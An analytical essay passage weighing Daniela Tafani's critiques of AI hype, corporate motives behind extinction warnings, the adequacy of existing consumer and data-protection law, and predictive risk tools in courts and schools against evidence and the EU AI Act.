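The Remote Labor Index, a more ordinary measure, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), when the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent. Tafani wrote in 2024 that the replacement of workers by computers was a myth with no basis in the current state of the technology. The index suggests that this was close to the truth when she wrote it but no longer is. More than half of the projects still fall short of a professional's standard, so a client who gives an agent a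 project without checking the result is committing the functionality fallacy.

The first-step fallacy is a weaker argument. The joke about the monkey works because we already know that no tree reaches the moon. Nobody knew in 2023 how far language models would go, and observers who treated their early successes as a first step turned out to be right about mathematics and a good deal of office work, though they may still be wrong about understanding or consciousness. In May 2026, Italian sceptics circulated an open letter calling for a "realistic" view of AI. Beppe refused to sign it, arguing in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) that working differently from a brain isn't necessarily a defect, and that what counts is whether the systems can do the tasks we give them. Risk should be judged by the same standard, because a system that can find a dangerous flaw in a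 bank's software is dangerous whether or not it understands banking.

This removes one reason for dismissing the worry about human extinction, namely the claim that the machines are no cleverer than a washing machine, but it doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

### Who gains from the warnings

In the 2024 article, Tafani turns from AI's capabilities to power. Against talk of value alignment, she argues that the political problem is a misalignment between the interests of the technology monopolies and the public interest. The monopolies want profit and a dominant position, while the public would benefit from systems that give workers more power and that people can use freely without being watched. She takes this idea from an article by Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss, Mariana Mazzucato and others, who advised following the money.

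The business activities of Musk and OpenAI in 2023 give her argument some support. Musk signed the call for a pause in the same month he incorporated his AI company, xAI. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's planned AI law while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking governments around the world for regulation.

But some of the people who gave the most alarming warnings had nothing to sell. In the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. He works at a non-profit institute and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which would ruin the companies whose products he was supposedly advertising. Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research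 underlies modern machine learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

Tafani responds by placing such people in a family of ideologies known by the acronym TESCREAL, which runs from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions now. This may describe Yudkowsky, but it describes Hinton poorly, and in any case holding an ideology is a different charge from selling something. A more defensible version of her claim is that even a sincere warning can work as marketing, because a company gains when the public hears that its product is powerful enough to end the world. That could well be true, but it leaves open whether we should heed the warning.

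By 2026 the warnings came with more specific demands. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

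David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). He and Tafani want opposite things, though their accusations sound alike. Sacks suspects a large company of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Tafani's original charge was that companies talk about ethics to avoid binding rules altogether. Amodei's proposal counts against her charge, since a government that could forbid Anthropic's training runs would bind Anthropic. It doesn't refute Sacks, because a rule can restrain a company and still protect it from competitors. The employees' letter is harder to explain as a sales technique, because many of the signatories presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, although they would lose much less by signing a letter than from an actual slowdown.

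Tafani's most recent work suggests an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Tafani (2025), in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, returns to Louis Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in 1913 that a country choosing between regulating competition and regulating monopolies is choosing a form of government. Brandeis held that even a well-behaved monopoly is an absolutism, which is also Tafani's point about the benevolent despot. By this standard, Amodei's law would supervise a few very powerful companies but leave their power in place, even if the proposal is sincere. But breaking up the companies would produce more competitors, and the pause letter attributed the danger to competition. Someone who accepts both Brandeis's worry and the letter's needs a policy that reduces private power without speeding up the race, and neither splitting the companies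 nor licensing them obviously does that.

### The law that already exists

If AI systems are products, the laws on products, advertising and personal data should already cover them. Tafani calls the belief that they don't the myth of the legal vacuum. Legislators who think each new technology needs its own statute will always lag behind, and companies can sell whatever they like in the meantime. She grants that it may be unclear how an old law applies to a new case, especially without precedents, but she calls this vagueness rather than a legal vacuum.

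Within days of the pause letter, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority relied on an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. It objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the system, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with a privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

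The final decision took much longer. In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and, using a power it had never used before, ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. One member of the mailing list thought the campaign a much heavier penalty than the fine. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal, leaving the courts to decide how far existing law reached. The case confirms that there was no legal vacuum. It also shows how slow existing law can be, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by the time of the decision.

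For the United States, Tafani relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In February 2023 the FTC warned companies not to claim that their products could do more than any current AI can. Tafani reports that it cited trustworthy predictions of human behaviour as an example of science fiction and suggested that it might act against companies that made unfounded claims. In April the FTC and three other federal agencies declared that the law contains no exemption for AI. In 2024 DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC found that it had never tested whether the service performed like a lawyer. Because the FTC's standard requires evidence at the time of sale, a claim that was deceptive in 2023 may be honest now.

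In October 2026, CBS News reported in "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" that the FTC was using its consumer protection powers to investigate both companies. The subpoenas, which are not findings of wrongdoing, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC, founded in 1914, was questioning the leading laboratories about the safety of their systems without waiting for an AI statute, much as Tafani had said it could.

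Existing law does have gaps, however. The EU's product liability rules dated from 1985, and it was uncertain whether software counted as a product until legislators rewrote them in 2024 to include it. Stanley had been selling his snake oil liniment since the 1890s, but the federal government could prosecute him only under a new statute, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. He was fined $20 in 1916.

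The larger gap is in how existing law covers the dangers the letters warned about. Consumer and liability law mostly deals with products sold or offered to the public, and it often acts after they have hurt someone. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally has no customers to deceive, and compensation is useless for a harm that nobody survives. Tafani can reply that such a harm is speculative and the others are not, but that is a judgement about what AI systems will be able to do, which her legal argument cannot settle.

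## Predicting individuals, the case for a ban, and the EU AI Act

In the 2024 essay *Do AI systems have politics?*, Tafani argues that software which forecasts a person's behaviour, and so determines how an institution treats that person, doesn't work and would violate people's rights even if it did. The second objection makes her case against predictive systems less dependent on what AI will be able to do. She proposes a ban because she thinks such software is incompatible with the rule of law, meaning government by general, public and predictable laws that apply equally to everyone.

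### Technologies with built-in politics

The essay takes its title and framework from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who described two ways a technology can be political. In one, a particular design settles a dispute, and a different design would have had different politics. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers without cars. Later scholars have doubted the story, since the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

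Other technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of authority. Plato thought that a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, and Engels said much the same of a large factory. Redesigning such a technology doesn't change this, so the decision that matters is whether to adopt it at all. Tafani places predictive optimisation in this group.

The term "predictive optimisation" comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). It means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, a program sold to American courts, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a hearing, and judges consult the score when they decide on release or bail. HireVue estimates how well applicants would do a job, and Navigate estimates which students will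 drop out. A college that admits everyone above a published test score is not using predictive optimisation, because it applies a rule that somebody wrote. A program that imitates admissions officers' past decisions doesn't count either, because it doesn't forecast anything.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases of predictive optimisation, and examined eight of the most consequential for seven flaws. One flaw is that the data rarely record what the institution cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show arrests, and police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. Another is that a tool may be used in a place unlike the one its training data came from. Violent reoffending is more than ten times as common in one pretrial tool's training data as in some of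 the American districts that use it, so the tool labels too many people there dangerous. A correct forecast can also lead to a useless decision, as when a college offers tutoring to a student who will leave because she is moving to another city.

They report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of tool and flaw. The evidence is strong for COMPAS, which many researchers have studied. In one experiment, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula using two facts about the defendant nearly matched it, although COMPAS had 137 available. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence is partial for every flaw, and they sometimes rely on their own reasoning from similar products.

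Tafani also cites The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The American news site tested Geolitica, software that told police where and when to expect crime, by comparing 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a per cent, matched a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and police shift. This figure exaggerates the failure somewhat. Geolitica issued about 80 forecasts a day for a town with roughly one such crime a day, so even if it had predicted every crime, only one or two per cent of its forecasts would have been correct. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives a better measure, the share of crimes predicted. Geolitica predicted 34 of 336, or 10 per cent, which the journalists rated slightly better than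 throwing darts at a map.

The result is bad for Geolitica but provides little evidence about predictive optimisation, Tafani's main target. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude such software from that category because it sends officers to places and doesn't make decisions about individuals.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) assess the court tools more favourably in *Man and Machine*, a review of mostly American research, concluding that they have "meaningful predictive power". The usual measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The reviewers also warn that validation studies vary in quality and provide little evidence of how a tool performs elsewhere.

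### A worked example

Suppose a court deals with 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 will reoffend if released. A tool classifies 70 per cent of each group correctly, so it flags 70 of the 100 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 270 of the 900 who won't. Of the 340 people it flags, about 21 per cent would reoffend if released.

Tafani has compared such forecasts to astrology, and her 2024 essay quotes Edward Snowden's view that they are only slightly more accurate than palm reading. A palm reader's flags would be right about 10 per cent of the time, the same as picking defendants at random, and the tool's flags are right about twice as often. The tool is also informative about the people it doesn't flag, since only 30 of those 660, fewer than 5 per cent, reoffend. So the comparison with astrology is wrong. But a judge who jailed everyone with a flag would jail almost four people who would not have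 reoffended for each one who would have.

The tool is wrong so often because reoffending is fairly rare, and it would be wrong even more often for a rarer crime. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how selective a tool must be for half its flags to be right. The tool in the example flags future reoffenders 2.3 times as often as other people (70 per cent against 30). The odds that a defendant reoffends start at 1 to 9, and a flag multiplies them by 2.3, so 21 per cent of flagged defendants reoffend. To reach 50 per cent, the tool would have to flag future reoffenders nine times as often as other people.

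Arrests for violent crime while awaiting trial are rarer still, at 2 to 5 per cent of defendants in most American jurisdictions. At 3 per cent, the required ratio is 32, and Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve between 2 and 6. Even at 6, a flag for violence would be correct for about one in six people flagged. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change how people are ranked. Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that heavy policing makes flags less reliable. Harmless residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood collect more entries on their records, so more of them cross the threshold, even if the neighbourhood has no more crime than others.

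This supports a narrower claim than Tafani's. The tools do predict, but they predict rare violence too poorly to justify locking someone up because a tool flagged them.

### Producing what they predict

Tafani argues that these systems bring about the outcomes they are meant to predict. A lender who expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If poverty correlates with being stopped by the police, and the police use that correlation to choose whom to stop, their stops reinforce it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail because a defendant looks risky can make reoffending more likely.

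The claim that forecasts make themselves true fits awkwardly with the claim that the systems don't work, because a self-fulfilling forecast will pass an accuracy test. The two claims are compatible if we treat the accuracy of a system already in use as poor evidence that it can predict. Not every forecast makes itself true. A defendant in jail can't prove the forecast wrong, so the error stays hidden. Helpful decisions can even make a forecast false. One hospital model learned that asthma patients were at low risk of readmission, but they had done well because doctors sent them to intensive care.

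In *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, Tafani objects that INVALSI, Italy's national institute for school testing, uses opaque test scores to add a "fragility" label to individual pupils' records. It also asks children of 10 or 11 whether they have a room to study in and whether they expect to always have enough money to live on. She argues that a system predicting dropout from such data would automate segregation by social class.

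It might if the school used the forecast to move poor children into a less demanding course, but the effect could be the reverse if the school used it to give them extra teaching. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that we can't assess the harm done by such systems without looking at the organisations that use them. This is a problem for Tafani's use of Winner, since the politics of the school forecast depend heavily on what the school does with it. She could answer that even a school offering extra teaching would have to question children about their parents' money, which is a good objection to this system but not to every forecast.

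### If the predictions were accurate

Tafani's argument about rights starts from the Kantian distinction between persons and things. She holds that these systems deny people any capacity to determine their own lives. As her milk example suggested, this objection has more force against the decision than against the forecast. A score can reflect the fact that a fifth of people with a certain record reoffend without implying that this defendant's future is fixed. But a defendant kept in jail because of the score loses his freedom for what other people did. Tafani's epigraph is from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen demands the sentence first and the verdict afterwards. That complaint would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool, because the defendant hasn't yet done what it predicts.

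Equality before the law requires that the same act have the same legal consequences, whoever commits it. Suppose two people steal the same bicycle, and only one is kept in jail, because he is younger and has moved house often. Tafani would say that the court has treated them unequally on grounds unrelated to the theft. This is a serious objection, although the law already draws some distinctions of this kind. Careful fifteen-year-olds cannot get driving licences because of how other fifteen-year-olds drive, and in many legal systems judges must consider whether a defendant is dangerous before granting bail.

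Tafani also appeals to legal certainty, the principle that people can know in advance how the state will respond to what they do. With an opaque model, any habit might count against them. Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state that replaces the minimum driving age with a risk score. Accidents fall at first, but families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. This is an objection to secrecy rather than to prediction. Some courts use a pretrial tool with nine factors and simple published points, so a defendant could work out the score on paper.

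Her most original point is about the boundaries between law and the rest of life. Data brokers sort people into groups such as "heavy purchasers" of pregnancy tests, or those with an interest in brain tumours. If anything in the data may count in any decision, someone's chance of a job or of release can depend on religion, health or shopping. Tafani borrows from Maria Chiara Pievatolo the idea of a "dynamic *ancien régime*". As in France before 1789, people's rights depend on their status, but that status now keeps shifting and nobody can see it. Accurate predictions make this worse, because an institution has more reason to use the purchase of a pregnancy test as evidence if it does predict something.

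None of these objections depends on machine learning. If it is wrong to jail people for what similar people did, it is also wrong when the prediction comes from a 1990s points table. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of the risk tools now in use are older statistical scales, and they could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in criminal justice, at the parole board in Pennsylvania. A ban that strictly followed the definition of predictive optimisation would therefore miss most of the tools courts use.

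### A ban, a presumption and antitrust

Tafani wants to ban the sale and use of predictive optimisation for decisions that significantly affect people's lives, as one would ban any dangerous product that doesn't work. She would also treat advertisements for it as misleading, a proposal to which the FTC's warning about predicting behaviour is relevant.

In *Automaticamente illegali* ("Automatically unlawful"), Tafani also writes favourably about a less absolute remedy, the "default illegality" proposed by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri. High-risk AI systems would be unlawful until their makers proved that the systems were accurate and fair, did not discriminate or manipulate, and had a legitimate purpose and legal basis. Roughly the same rule applies to new medicines, which nobody may sell until the manufacturer has shown that they are safe and effective.

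Wang and colleagues likewise put the burden of proof on developers, and do not call for a general ban. They criticise the systems for failing to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their makers promise, so a system that did deliver them would escape much of the criticism. Tafani's argument about rights leaves no such exception, because if even accurate prediction treats people as things, no proof of accuracy should make it lawful. She needs that argument to justify a ban, since her claim that the systems don't work supports only default illegality.

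The proposal also responds to what Marco Giraudo, a scholar of law and economics, calls a legal bubble. A company in a legal bubble builds its business on breaking existing rights and bets that the law will later give way, much as investors in a financial bubble overpay for an asset because they expect somebody else to pay even more. Tafani applies this to companies that collected personal data unlawfully on a huge scale and expected a "legal rescue" in the name of unstoppable innovation. The bet becomes safer as the company grows, because enforcing the old law would then destroy a service that millions of people use. A presumption of illegality would make the company settle the legal question before it built the business.

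*Governi privati* emphasizes monopoly instead. Tafani calls opposition to it the only democratic approach to AI. She cites Senator John Sherman, who told Congress in 1890 that a country unwilling to endure a political king should not endure a king over the production and sale of necessities. She argues that from the 1970s American courts lost sight of this principle and asked mainly whether a dominant company had raised its prices. She wants the law to address the power itself, including power from exclusive access to personal data and computing infrastructure.

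Breaking up the technology giants might weaken surveillance advertising, but it would do little about the systems in this section, where the power that worries Tafani mostly belongs to the state. A specialist company sells COMPAS, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has its own tool for deciding which families to investigate for child abuse, and INVALSI is a public body. The court tools also work with a few ordinary facts, such as age and criminal record, so they don't need Google's data centres.

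### What the EU AI Act forbids and allows

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the expected harm increases. Tafani aimed her comparison with the benevolent despot at this law, since assessing a system's risks leaves its power over people in place. She also draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's point that someone can violate a right without causing harm. If the police unlawfully search a flat while the tenant is away and leave everything in its place, they violate her rights even if she never suffers from it. Tafani concludes that the Act lets companies violate fundamental rights with impunity as long as no harm is foreseeable.

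The text partly supports her. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, contrary to her statement in March 2024 that the text requires "only" an assessment. The version she cited already banned predicting, "based solely" on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The preamble justifies this ban by the presumption of innocence and adds that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, which is very close to Tafani's argument. Article 5 also prohibits most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, which she also criticises. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

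The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a tool that also uses verifiable facts about past offences, and only supports a human decision, can remain lawful. Software that predicts where crimes will happen, such as Geolitica, can also remain lawful. Most systems for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and welfare benefits are classed as "high-risk", so providers may sell them if they manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The legislators accepted something like Tafani's principle for predicting crime, but not for hiring or lending.

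Human oversight may be less effective than it sounds. Catalonia requires a risk assessment before it permanently releases a prisoner, and staff can overrule the score from its tool, RisCanvi. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), in some reported cases staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score when they opposed parole.

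The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards weren't ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for this class of system. The Commission also proposed loosening data protection law to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Tafani could fairly cite this proposal as the kind of legal change that companies had been counting on to rescue them. The delay is weaker evidence, since it only postpones the duties.

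"With impunity" is too strong in any case, because the AI Act doesn't replace other law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency makes an automated decision about a person when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts such decisions whether or not anyone proves harm.

There is also a good case for sorting systems by risk. The same statistical method can warn a nurse about an infection or keep a man in jail, and a law that treated both uses alike would either forbid the warning or permit the jailing. Even Wang and colleagues see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, and demand more justification when the stakes are high and people have no alternative. Under the AI Act, as under default illegality, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before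 selling it. The weakness is that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

### Judges without software

If a court stops using a prediction tool, a judge will still decide who goes to jail, and judges can be biased and inconsistent too. They may also give reasons that hide the real basis for their decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York data that an algorithm could jail about 42 per cent fewer defendants with no increase in crime. This was a simulation, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparisons between machines and judges as mixed overall. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied judges who overruled a tool's bail recommendations. About 90 per cent of them did worse than the tool would have, while the rest did better.

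Tafani's best reply is that a judge has to give reasons, which a defendant can challenge and a higher court can reject. A flawed tool can also repeat the same error across a country, whereas a harsh judge affects one courtroom. This reply is a strong argument against secret scores but a weaker one against a published scale that a judge must explain in open court. A ban that removed such a scale could leave more people in jail.

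A judge's intuition is only one alternative to the tool. For scarce goods such as university places, Wang and colleagues suggest public rules, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Neither suits bail, but Pollanen's arithmetic applies to judges as much as to software. Judges who try to pick out the 3 per cent of defendants who will be arrested for violence will also be wrong about most of the people they pick, unless they are far more discerning than any existing tool. That is a reason to detain fewer people on predictions of rare violence, whether a judge or a tool makes them.
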